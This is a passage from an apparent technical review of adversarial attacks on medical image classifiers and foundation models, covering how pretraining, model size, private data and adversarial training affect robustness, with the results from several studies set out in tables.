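Neyshabur and colleagues also blended the weights of two trained networks in varying proportions. Blends of two fine-tuned networks performed about as well as the originals. Blends of two networks trained from random weights performed much worse, even when both had started from the same random weights. A shared starting point therefore isn't enough to keep two networks close, so what was learned on ImageNet must also matter. Bortsova and colleagues couldn't separate these two factors, because each of their randomly initialised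 networks started from different weights. However, Neyshabur and colleagues ran no attacks, so the link between similar features and shared weaknesses is an inference.

### Does similarity explain the results?

The mixed pairs on fundus photographs fit this explanation well, since attacks worked best when the target and surrogate were both pretrained or both randomly initialized. With the same architecture, random surrogates lowered the AUC of random targets from 86 to 44, but that of pretrained targets only from 94 to 80. If pretraining simply made targets fragile, the pretrained targets should have been harmed more. Pretrained surrogates weren't better at attacking in general either, since they lowered the AUC of random targets only to 63.

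Identical starting weights can't fully explain why attacks transfer better between pretrained networks. Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 have different pretrained weights, yet attacks between their pretrained versions lowered the fundus AUC to 24, compared with 55 between randomly initialized versions. Bortsova and colleagues take this as support for the idea that pretrained networks retain features learned from ImageNet.

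The X-ray results are less consistent. When the architectures differed, attacks made with randomly initialized surrogates lowered the AUC of pretrained targets by 19 points and that of randomly initialized targets by 11. These surrogates had no ImageNet features to share with the targets, so the pretrained X-ray networks may have been somewhat more fragile in themselves. With the same architecture, though, the AUC fell by 23 points for pretrained targets and 27 for randomly initialized ones.

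Bortsova and colleagues also suggest that pretraining's effect on attack transfer is linked to its effect on clean performance. Pretraining raised the AUC by 8 points on fundus photographs, 3 on X-rays and 0 on lymph-node patches, and its effect on transfer followed the same order. They reason that a network that gains more from pretraining has retained more of it. Three tasks are too few to establish a trend. The reasoning could also explain why pretraining would make no difference on lymph-node patches, but not why it made attacks transfer less well there.

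Inception-v3 has about three times as many parameters as DenseNet-121, but neither was consistently more robust. Inception-v3 tended to be more vulnerable on X-rays, and DenseNet-121 was slightly more vulnerable on lymph-node patches. Size could still matter indirectly. Raghu and colleagues found that larger networks change less during training, so a large pretrained network might keep more of what it shares with an attacker's surrogate. Testing this would require training several sizes of network from one family, each from both ImageNet weights and random initialization.

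### Private training data

An outside attacker often can't obtain the images a hospital used to train its network. To simulate this, Bortsova and colleagues split each dataset into two halves with no patients in common. They trained the target on one half and the surrogate on the same half, the other half, or a quarter of the dataset taken from that other half. All these networks started from random weights. The table gives the target's AUC under attack.

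| Surrogate's training images | Fundus, same architecture | Fundus, different | X-rays, same | X-rays, different | Lymph nodes, same | Lymph nodes, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as target's | 44 | 55 | 48 | 64 | 41 | 71 |
| Separate, equal number | 56 | 66 | 56 | 65 | 67 | 74 |
| Separate, half as many | 75 | 80 | 59 | 69 | 65 | 71 |

When the two models had the same architecture, training them on separate halves of the images weakened the attack by 12 points on fundus photographs, 8 on X-rays and 26 on lymph-node patches, although both halves came from the same source. Images from a different hospital might weaken it further. When the architectures differed, training on separate images added substantial protection only on fundus photographs.

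The team then trained the target models on about 3,900 fundus photographs, 4,000 X-rays and 14,900 lymph-node patches, a tenth of the first half of each dataset. They trained the surrogates on all of the other half. In each row below, the target and surrogate were initialized the same way.

| Start | Attack | Fundus | X-rays | Lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | None | 88 | 69 | 79 |
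| ImageNet | Same architecture | 13 | 58 | 73 |
| ImageNet | Different architecture | 45 | 62 | 75 |
| Random | None | 61 | 64 | 81 |
| Random | Same architecture | 60 | 63 | 78 |
| Random | Different architecture | 60 | 63 | 79 |

Attacks on the randomly initialized networks almost entirely failed. The fundus network was barely useful to begin with, but the lymph-node network was reasonably accurate and still lost only 3 points. Private data protected the pretrained fundus network much less. Its AUC fell from 88 to 13 even though the attacker had none of its training images. A hospital that fine-tunes a public network on a few thousand fundus photographs therefore can't rely on keeping those photographs secret to protect the network.

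The lymph-node results also weaken the case for the proposed link with clean performance. With the small training set, pretraining slightly lowered the clean AUC but slightly increased transfer. One possible reason is that training on the small set overwrote less of the ImageNet features than training on the full 147,000 patches did.

### White-box evidence

Transfer attacks can behave differently from attacks with full access. PGD is normally stronger than FGSM when the attacker has the network's weights, but on fundus photographs FGSM transferred better between randomly initialised networks, with an average AUC of 44 compared with 56 for PGD. We therefore can't conclude from the transfer results whether pretraining makes a network less robust to attacks with full access.

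Networks trained from random weights can still be vulnerable to attack. Rodriguez and colleagues attacked only networks trained this way, and PGD reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on X-rays almost to zero. It did the same to Ma and colleagues' fine-tuned ResNet-50, so these results can't show whether random or pretrained weights leave a network more vulnerable.

Minagi and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They trained Inception-v3 from random weights for the three tasks that Hirano and colleagues had used, and computed universal perturbations with full access to its weights. The table gives the percentage of answers that these perturbations changed. The size limit on perturbations was twice as large in the random-start tests as for the pretrained results from everyday photographs. The pretrained results from medical images come from Hirano and colleagues, who apparently also used the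 smaller limit.

| Task | Clean accuracy, ImageNet start | Clean accuracy, random start | Medical-image pattern, ImageNet start | Medical-image pattern, random start | Everyday-photo pattern, ImageNet start | Everyday-photo pattern, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 87.7 | 79.2 | 92.2 | 92.7 | about 80 | 50.0 |
| OCT scans | 95.5 | 95.3 | 73.9 | 74.5 | about 60 | 75.3 |
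| Chest X-rays | 97.6 | 97.8 | 81.7 | 45.9 | about 50 | 22.2 |

The X-ray networks are the fairest pair to compare because their clean accuracy is almost equal. The random-start network was more resistant to both kinds of pattern, even at twice the perturbation. On skin lesions, the pattern made from everyday photographs was also less effective against the random-start network. This fits the idea that fine-tuned networks still respond to features of everyday photographs, although the random-start network was also less accurate. The OCT results provide little evidence because a pattern that forces a single diagnosis on every patient already changes about 75% of answers.

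This is moderate evidence that ImageNet weights can reduce white-box robustness to universal perturbations. The effect may not extend to perturbations computed separately for each image. The random-start networks trained for 300 passes through the data and the pretrained ones for 50, so training length could explain part of the difference, either directly or through gradient masking. Running PGD and Square Attack on the same X-ray networks, at several values of ε below 1/255, would be a better test.

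Other white-box evidence is indirect. Bortsova and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika in which ordinary ImageNet pretraining did not improve the robustness of networks that were then adversarially trained on everyday photographs. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) attacked seven architectures on four medical datasets. Because all the networks had ImageNet weights and none was fine-tuned, the results can't show how different starting weights would affect the robustness of a working diagnostic network.

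### Attacks computed on public weights

The surrogates in Bortsova and colleagues' tests had learned the same medical task as the target. Recent work on other kinds of image suggests that an attacker may not need to train a surrogate at all. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, attacked fine-tuned networks using only the public network, or backbone, from which the developer had started. If B(x) is the list of features that the backbone computes from image x, the attack looks for

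the x′ that maximises 1 − cos(B(x), B(x′)), subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of features point in the same direction, so the attack lowers it by turning the features away from their original direction. It doesn't require the diagnosis or the target's training data. PGD starts from a random point in the ball because the cosine is at its maximum at the original image, so the gradient there is zero and PGD would never move.

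Arakelyan and colleagues trained 352 networks from 21 public backbones on four datasets of everyday photographs. The backbone attack was nearly as effective as white-box attacks and beat almost all attacks from fine-tuned surrogates. Surrogate attacks worked well when the target's developer had trained only the new top layers, but much less well when the developer had fine-tuned all the weights. The backbone attack was effective in both cases. It also beat Square Attack, but the team allowed Square Attack only 10 queries per image, far fewer than such attacks usually need.

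The results may not carry over fully to medical images. In Neyshabur and colleagues' X-ray networks, the first group of blocks had a similarity of 0.82 between two fine-tuned networks but only 0.46 between a fine-tuned network and its ImageNet original. Attacks made with a surrogate fine-tuned on X-rays might therefore work better against an X-ray network than attacks made with the public backbone alone.

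Attacks of this kind have worked in other specialised fields. *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) describes an attack that computes a perturbation by activating selected neurons in a public network. The attack lowered the accuracy of fine-tuned networks by 48% and 60% on two sets of aerial images. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) reports that attacks computed on public models of EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity) can transfer to private models built on those models. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) addresses the harder problem of forcing a particular wrong answer without access to the task for which the developer adapted the public model.

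Networks can also share weaknesses without sharing starting weights. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) computed one pattern on UNI2-h, a public model of tissue images. The same pattern lowered the accuracy of a separately trained model, Virchow2, from 97.2% to 25.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that such models have learned similar representations of tissue. Their ε was 20/255, almost eight times that of Bortsova and colleagues, so the two sets of results aren't comparable in strength.

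### The cost of avoiding standard components

Bortsova and colleagues advise developers of security-critical systems to make it harder for attackers to build a good surrogate. Developers could design a custom architecture, start from random weights and rely less on public datasets. Bortsova and colleagues also recommend that developers withhold details of the architecture, starting weights and training data, but still publish how they evaluated the system. They recommend these measures in addition to explicit defences, and only where the measures don't significantly reduce accuracy or slow development.

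Whether a random start helps depends on the task. If the attacker picks the most effective surrogate in the first table, a random start raises the fundus network's AUC under attack from 0 to 44 but lowers its AUC on clean images by 8 points. On X-rays, it raises the AUC under attack from 31 to 48 and lowers the clean AUC by 3 points. Both networks would still do worse than guessing under attack. On lymph-node patches, a random start doesn't reduce performance on clean images, but it lowers the worst result under attack from 61 to 41. Keeping the starting weights secret may not help much either, because an attacker can train surrogates from both random and ImageNet weights.

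Hospitals with little data would lose the most performance on clean images by starting from random weights. With about 3,900 fundus photographs, random weights lowered the clean AUC from 88 to 61. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) aims instead to make public models more robust during fine-tuning without reducing clean accuracy.

A smaller network might also reduce the performance lost by giving up pretrained weights. With 5,000 fundus photographs, a randomly initialised CBR-LargeT came within about a point of Raghu and colleagues' pretrained ResNet-50, and using it would follow the advice on both architecture and starting weights. But neither team tested how well attacks from pretrained networks transfer to CBR-LargeT, so its advantage against an outside attacker remains hypothetical.

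## Models pretrained on far more data than ImageNet

Many developers now start from foundation models, some of which have billions of parameters and were trained on over a hundred times as many images as ImageNet. The broadest study of robustness at this scale found that larger models were more robust, but none of its attacks used gradients. Three sizes of one foundation model all failed almost completely under PGD, a gradient-based attack. Few attack studies on medical foundation models have compared sizes.

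### A scaling law measured without gradients

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models on ImageNet photographs. The models had about 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, and their training sets had 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The team measured each model's attack success rate, the percentage of correctly classified photographs that it got wrong after a change to the image. They averaged this rate over six kinds of change and fitted a line:

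attack success rate = 141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(parameters)

On this line, the predicted rate falls by about 13 points for each tenfold increase in parameter count. It is 42% for ResNet-50, which has 25.6 million parameters, and 29% for a model ten times larger.

Individual models can be far from the line. The largest of the four models in DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, has 1.1 billion parameters and a success rate of 10.3%, while the line predicts about 20%. SwinV2-L has 198 million parameters and a success rate of 16.8%, while the line predicts 30%. These gaps are about as large as the change the line predicts for a tenfold increase in size.

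Larger models also tend to have larger training sets, with a correlation of 0.59 between the two in this sample. Zimmerli and colleagues therefore fitted both at once:

attack success rate = 137.67 − 12.53 · log₁₀(parameters) − 0.46 · log₁₀(training images)

At a fixed model size, training on ten times as many images lowers the predicted rate by only half a point, compared with 3.2 points in a fit that ignores model size. The team rotated the data to its principal components before fitting to separate the influence of model size from that of the number of images. If they kept both components, however, the result is the same as an ordinary regression on the original variables. The fit also leaves out architecture and training method. The DINOv2 family is better evidence for an effect of model size, because all four models learned from the same 142 million images and the larger ones had lower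 success rates.

The six kinds of change are random shifts in colour, contrast or brightness; two sets of geometric masks laid over the photograph; inserted objects; corruptions such as noise and blur; and artistic versions of the same subjects. None of them uses the tested model's gradients. Zimmerli and colleagues set no limit on the size of the changes, many of which are obvious to a viewer.

Their results therefore concern natural robustness, which is how well a model copes with changes not designed to fool it. Adversarial robustness depends on the worst change within a size limit. As in the earlier linear example, a model can withstand random changes but fail under an attack of the same size. The fit doesn't predict robustness to PGD, and the team leaves gradient attacks to future work.

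### Three sizes of DINOv2 under PGD

*Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer et al., 2026) ran gradient attacks on three of the four DINOv2 models. The models' task was to find other photographs of the same Oxford landmark. PGD took 50 steps at ε = 3/255 and turned each image's features away from their original direction, much like the backbone attack described earlier. The paper also used the structure invariant attack (SIA), which averages gradients over randomly transformed copies of the image so that the perturbation survives later processing. The table gives mean average precision, which is 100 when the model ranks every matching photograph ahead of all the others.

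| Model | Parameters | No attack | PGD | SIA | SIA, with dithering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 21 million | 84.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 72.0 |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 88.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 82.8 |
| ViT-L | 300 million | 88.9 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 88.9 |

Without a defence, a fourteenfold increase in parameters made almost no difference to robustness, even though larger models in the same family had been more robust in the tests without gradients. However, ε = 3/255 is three times the limit at which PGD had already defeated Benz and colleagues' undefended ResNet-50. Belousov and colleagues tested no smaller ε, so the three sizes might differ under perturbations too small to defeat all of them.

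The last column shows the effect of dithering, a defence that reduces each colour channel to a few brightness levels, three in this case, and passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours. This preserves the average brightness of an area but removes much of a small perturbation. The larger models did much better with this defence, partly because they coped better with dithered images in general. But the attackers in this comparison didn't take the dithering into account. The team tested attackers who took it into account on the smallest model only, where they lowered the score from 72.0 to 67.6.

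A different defence produced the opposite ranking. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) uses the same three models to find defects in manufactured objects. Under 20 steps of PGD, the smallest model, ViT-S, had an AUC of 76.2, compared with 68.0 for the middle one, ViT-B, and 69.8 for the largest. The paper gives two different attack limits for this experiment. The paper suggests that deeper networks amplify small changes, but ViT-S and ViT-B both have 12 layers, so depth can't explain the gap between them. Earlier work also found that ViT-S was the best of the three at this kind of task without any attack, which may account for part of its lead.

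More pretraining data doesn't by itself make a model robust either. In *Robust-LLaVA* (2025), a ViT-L pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet was more accurate on unaltered images than a smaller, adversarially trained ViT-B, but had minimal resistance to white-box attacks. The ViT-B was moderately robust.

### Medical vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in words. In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) attacked several such models on OmniMedVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about eight kinds of medical image. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B, a general model with 4 billion parameters, on 71,333 of the questions, producing one version that answers directly and another that writes out its reasoning first. Their adversarial fine-tuning method, also called SafeMed-R1, trains the model on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs.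 The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the eight kinds of image.

| Model | Fine-tuning on the task | No attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | None | 63.5 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 61.5 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | None | 78.0 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 75.0 | 57.8 |
| MedGemma-4B | None | 68.8 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, direct | Standard | 95.4 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, reasoning | Standard | 94.3 | 25.1 |
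| Qwen3-VL-4B, direct | Adversarial | 92.8 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, reasoning | Adversarial | 91.5 | 84.5 |

Under attack, the accuracy of the models with standard fine-tuning fell from about 95% to about 25%, the accuracy expected from random guessing if every question had four options. Adversarial fine-tuning lowered accuracy on clean images by about 3 points and raised accuracy under attack by more than 55 points.

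Pramana and colleagues don't give ε or the number of steps for the PGD attack on images in their final tests, so the 84.5% can't be compared with results from other studies. During training, PGD took five steps of 0.002 with ε = 0.01, but it changed the input embeddings, the vectors into which the model converts its input, so this ε can't be converted to brightness steps. The team used only PGD and didn't check for gradient masking, so a stronger attack might lower the figure considerably.

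The team fine-tuned the model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each chosen weight matrix. If W is a matrix with d rows and d columns, the adapted layer uses

W + B·A

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. With d = 1,024 and r = 16, the correction has 32,768 weights, about 3% of the 1,048,576 in W. In SafeMed-R1, LoRA trains 42.5 million weights in the first stage and 85 million in the second. Only trained weights count in the law of robustness, so by that measure these models are closer in size to an ordinary vision transformer than to a network of 4 billion parameters. (The paper gives 42.5 million as 0.57% of the total, which would imply a model of about 7.5 billion, so the published figures disagree about the size.)

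The two pairs of Qwen models without fine-tuning come closest to a comparison of sizes. Under PGD, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models scored within 0.2 points of each other, and the 4-billion model scored 1.8 points higher than the 8-billion one. The larger model in each pair lost 1 to 2 points less under attack, but it also started 2 to 3 points lower. These models' scores for each kind of image are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 questions per kind, or 800 in total. The standard error of each average would then be about 1.7 points, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

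These pairs also provide little evidence about the effect of the image encoder's size. The two Qwen2.5 models use the same image encoder design, and most of the larger model's extra parameters are in the part that handles language. An attack on the image might therefore be about equally difficult against both models.

Fine-tuning affected robustness much more than size did. The untuned Qwen3-VL-4B kept 59.5% accuracy under PGD, while the fine-tuned version that answers directly kept 26.1%, although the two have almost the same number of parameters. This may be because the untuned model relied more on the wording of the questions, which the attack didn't change. The paper also doesn't confirm that the attack settings were the same for every model, so different settings could explain the gap.

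Transfer attacks also succeed at very different rates across vision-language models. *When Background Matters* (2026) scores attack success from 0 to 1 and reports 0.672 for InternVL, a general open model, 0.408 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.340 for MedVLM-R1, a medical model trained to reason. The paper suggests that models designed for reasoning resist attack better. But these models also differ in size, training data and resemblance to the attacker's surrogates, any of which could affect the scores.

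### Pathology and segmentation models

The pathology models that Wang and colleagues attacked include some of the largest image encoders in medicine. They froze each of seven models and trained a simple classifier on its features to recognise nine types of tissue from bowel cancer samples. The universal pattern described earlier, which they computed on UNI2-h, lowered that model's accuracy to 12.3%. It also lowered the accuracy of Prov-GigaPath, which has about 1.1 billion parameters, from 96.4% to 48.7%.

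Virchow2, with about 630 million parameters, fell further, but this isn't good evidence that the larger model is more robust. UNI2-h, with about 680 million parameters, is closer to Virchow2 in design, so the pattern may transfer better between those two. A fair comparison of the models' robustness would attack each one separately at several much smaller values of ε. When Wang and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each image, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 0.0%, so that test couldn't show differences between models.

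The team also needed only 900 images and about 13 minutes on one graphics card to compute a pattern, and using 100,000 images did not significantly improve the attack. The same pattern lowered accuracy by about 20 points on tissue from other cancers. Random noise with the same limit of 20/255 had a negligible effect on all seven models, which illustrates the difference between natural and adversarial robustness.

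Evidence on segmentation models is less clear. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models* (2024) reports that SAM-Med3D, a foundation model for three-dimensional scans, lost less performance under transfer attacks than models trained on single datasets, and attributes this to its large-scale training. The surrogate models used to generate the attacks may also have been less similar to SAM-Med3D than to the other models, which would make the attacks less effective against it.

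Attackers can also start from the public model, as in the backbone attack. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (2024) does this to a medical version of the Segment Anything Model (SAM), using ten steps and an ε of 10, presumably in brightness levels. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) ran white-box FGSM and PGD attacks on CLIPSeg, a segmentation model that takes written prompts, and found only a marginal loss of overlap with the correct outline. That study tested one model, so its result can't be attributed to size or pretraining.

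No published study appears to attack several sizes of one pathology, retinal or segmentation foundation model on the same medical task. Liu and colleagues compared three sizes of frozen DINOv3 on medical scans, but without attacks. Running PGD on those models at several values of ε below 1/255 would show whether size affects robustness before the attack becomes strong enough to defeat all three.

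### Scanners, stains and noise

Most robustness tests of medical foundation models use image changes of the kind a new scanner might cause rather than deliberate attacks, which hospitals are far less likely to encounter. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models under 40 kinds of change, including noise, blur, metal streaks on CT scans and variations in tissue stain, none of which used gradients. It adjusted each change to five levels of severity, using a standard measure of how similar the altered image looks to the original.

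For segmentation, the method of fine-tuning mattered most. Cui and colleagues measured the overlap between the predicted and correct outlines on a scale from 0 to 1. The image changes lowered this overlap by an average of 0.025 in models whose developers had fine-tuned every weight, and by 0.048 in those fine-tuned with LoRA. Much of that difference came from SAM-Med2D, where common changes such as noise and blur lowered the overlap by 0.051 with LoRA and 0.019 with full fine-tuning. For MedSAM, they lowered it by 0.025 with LoRA and 0.021 with full fine-tuning.

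*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses LoRA to make pathology models more stable, by training them on images of the same tissue under different stains and scanners. The training data may therefore matter as much for stability as the number of weights that training changes.

MedGemma's results show how far natural and adversarial robustness can differ. On questions from OmniMedVQA, non-adversarial changes to the images lowered its accuracy by only 3.1 points, the smallest loss among the five vision-language models that Cui and colleagues tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate on unaltered images, at 67.0%, but lost 36.1 points. In Pramana and colleagues' tests on the same benchmark, PGD lowered MedGemma-4B's accuracy by 14.4 points. The two teams used different samples of questions and possibly different versions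 of the model, but MedGemma's small loss under noise evidently did not mean it would withstand PGD equally well.

Retinal models have been tested more on natural image changes than on adversarial attacks. Gradient attacks on RETFound seem to be rare, but *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features* (2026) examines how its predictions respond to changes in the background of the photograph. Broad changes outside the blood vessels and optic disc affected the predictions more than painting over visible lesions did. Some of those areas may contain signs of disease, so this sensitivity isn't always a fault. RETFound is also an exception in the scale of its pretraining. According to *Deep Learning for Retinal Degeneration Assessment* (2025), it learned from 1.6 million retinal images, only slightly more than ImageNet contains.

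In pathology, researchers often test stability with PLISM, a set of 91 slides that shows closely matched tissue under every combination of 13 stains and seven scanners. A stable model should produce similar features for the same tissue on every slide. Stability can improve without any change in model size. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) tested H-optimus-0, a model with about 1.1 billion parameters, on a different set of slides. Fine-tuning raised its score for matching tissue across scanners from 0.91 to about 0.99.

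H0-mini is a much smaller model, with 86 million parameters, that its developers distilled from H-optimus-0. They present it as both robust and efficient, and it is reportedly more stable than larger models when the scanner or stain changes. However, *DistillPath* (2026) reports that H0-mini's matching score drops from 0.80 when only the scanner changes to 0.22 when the stain changes and 0.11 when both do.

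Wang and colleagues attacked seven models, including H0-mini, with a pattern computed on UNI2-h, and all seven lost substantial accuracy. A hospital that chose H0-mini for its stability across scanners would still need to test it against PGD.

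## Network size under adversarial training

On everyday photographs, larger networks are usually more robust than smaller ones after adversarial training. Rodriguez and colleagues found the opposite for medical networks with standard training. The benefit of size depends on having plenty of training images, and many hospitals have only a few thousand. The medical comparisons are too loosely matched to show which size is better.

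### Solving the min–max problem

Adversarial training looks for weights θ that minimise the worst-case loss, which is the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over the allowed perturbations δ. PGD searches for the worst perturbation, δ*, and the developer then updates the weights with δ* held fixed.

This could fail if each step made the network resist δ* but left it open to some other perturbation. Mądry and colleagues justify the procedure with Danskin's theorem. If the loss is smooth and there is a single worst perturbation, the theorem gives

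∇θ [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] = ∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

The worst perturbation shifts as the weights change, but the shift has almost no effect on the loss. At the maximum, each pixel is either at its limit or at a point where the loss is flat. A training step on the attacked image therefore also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real networks, because ReLU and max pooling have kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. In practice, the loss on attacked training images still fell steadily.

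### Why attacked images can need a larger network

Suppose an image has only two pixels. Two diseased images have brightness values (10, 11) and (14, 11), and a healthy one has (12, 10). A straight boundary at 10.5 on the second pixel separates them. But with ε = 0.6, an attacker can move the diseased images to (10, 10.5) and (14, 10.5), and the healthy one to (12, 10.5), halfway between them. A linear classifier that labels both of the moved diseased images correctly must also label the midpoint as diseased, so no straight boundary can resist every attack. A boundary that bends around the healthy image can resist them all, but the network needs extra units to produce the bend.

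Mądry and colleagues found signs of this on handwritten digits. They started with a network that had 2 filters in its first layer and 4 in its second, and kept doubling its size. Under PGD training, the smallest networks gave the same answer for every digit, although they could learn the task with standard training.

On CIFAR-10, the team compared a residual network with a version that had layers ten times wider, and so roughly a hundred times as many weights. The table shows percentage test accuracy at ε = 8/255.

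| Training | Clean, narrow | Clean, wide | FGSM, narrow | FGSM, wide | PGD, narrow | PGD, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.7 | 95.2 | 27.5 | 32.7 | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| On FGSM images | 87.4 | 90.3 | 90.9 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| On PGD images | 79.4 | 87.3 | 51.7 | 56.1 | 43.7 | 45.8 |

With PGD training, the wide network was 7.9 points more accurate than the narrow one on clean images but only 2.1 points more accurate under PGD. The attack lowered the wide network's accuracy by 41.5 points and the narrow network's by 35.7, so the wide network's lead under attack came entirely from its higher clean accuracy. A larger network may therefore have no advantage under attack on medical tasks where a small one is already about as accurate on clean images.

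The networks trained on FGSM images were more accurate under FGSM than on clean images, but they failed completely under PGD. A one-step attack produces such a narrow range of perturbations that a network can learn to recognise them. EfficientNet-B2 showed a similar pattern in the skin-lesion benchmark described earlier, so its failure may be due more to its training than to its small size.

### Size, data and compute on everyday photographs

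RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended networks by their best known robust accuracy. This is usually the AutoAttack result, or a lower figure if another evaluation found the network to be weaker. In April 2026, the top network on its CIFAR-10 list had a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Mądry and colleagues' wide network had 44.04%, and some defences scored lower. Some teams submitted networks of several sizes trained with the same method and the same extra images, which makes the effect of size easier to see. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the extra images in this table came from image generators. The parameter counts are for the standard networks, and the last column is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

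| Extra images | Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share kept under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 46 million | 85.0% | 56.3% | 66% |
| None | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 85.7% | 57.6% | 67% |
| 1 million | PreActResNet-18 | 11 million | 83.5% | 56.7% | 68% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 87.3% | 60.7% | 70% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 88.5% | 64.2% | 73% |
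| 100 million | PreActResNet-18 | 11 million | 87.4% | 58.5% | 67% |
| 100 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 87.5% | 63.4% | 72% |
| 100 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 88.7% | 66.1% | 74% |

Without extra training images, making a network nearly six times larger raised robust accuracy by only 1.4 points. With 1 million extra images, a sevenfold increase raised it by 3.5 points. The smallest network trained with 100 million extra images was slightly more robust than the largest network trained with none, though the training methods differed.

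The results with 100 million images are the best evidence here that network size itself can improve robustness. The 11- and 36-million-parameter networks had almost the same clean accuracy, yet the larger one was 4.9 points more robust. Better clean accuracy therefore can't explain the gain, although it could in Mądry and colleagues' experiment.

The network at the top of the leaderboard comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. It was still first according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). Bartoldson and colleagues adversarially trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images. For images of a given quality, they fitted

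loss ≈ A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. With high-quality images, the best use of ten times more compute is to make the network about 3 times larger and the training set about 3.3 times larger.

The previous leading network, which had 267 million parameters and reached 70.7% under AutoAttack, was too large for its training compute. With the same compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a 79-million-parameter network on more images and reached 71.6%. They reached 73.7% with a network of about 365 million parameters (estimated from its depth and width) trained on 500 million samples. They predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with unlimited compute.

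Architecture and training also matter on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) reports 50.2% robust accuracy at 4/255 for a modified ConvNeXt with 28.6 million parameters, only slightly more than ResNet-50. Its modified networks outperformed earlier ones across a range of sizes.

The scaling law can't predict results for a hospital with 5,000 images, a thousandth of the smallest training set used to fit it, but it suggests why a larger network might help little there. Increasing N shrinks only the first term, so if D is small, most of the loss may remain in the second. Bartoldson and colleagues also used almost every image only once in training, whereas a hospital would have to reuse its images hundreds of times.

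### Robust overfitting

That reuse causes a problem specific to adversarial training. In standard training, a large network can usually keep training after it has fitted all its images without losing much accuracy on new ones. In adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images often peaks and then falls, even though accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) reports this robust overfitting on four datasets of everyday images, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Stopping training at the right time matched the gains of almost all the more elaborate methods proposed up to then.

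Mądry and colleagues' results show why a large network could be more prone to overfitting. After PGD training, the average loss on attacked training images was 1.11 for the narrow network and 0.02 for the wide one. The wide network fitted these images almost perfectly but still misclassified more than half of the attacked test images. A network too small to fit the attacked training images has less opportunity to memorise them.

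Memorising can be especially harmful because some attacked images no longer match their labels. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) argues that such mismatches can explain robust overfitting. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best network at 8/255. Using answers from three team members and GPT-4, they judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Preliminary tests suggested that the attacks used in training can create such images too. In medicine, a perturbation could similarly blur the difference between adjacent grades of retinopathy, though medical studies often use a much smaller ε.

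As networks get larger, test error may fall, then rise, then fall again. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found this pattern, known as double descent, in adversarially trained WideResNets of different widths that used ReLU. A medium-sized network can therefore do worse than both a smaller and a larger one. Replacing ReLU with a smoother function, SiLU, removed the rise. A SiLU network of width 4 did as well as a ReLU network of width 15, which has about 14 times as many weights.

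Stopping early also has drawbacks. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* notes that clean and robust accuracy often peak at different times, so the developer has to give up some of one or the other. A hospital also needs to set aside validation images, which leaves fewer to train on, and attack them regularly during training.

### Medical sets of a few thousand images

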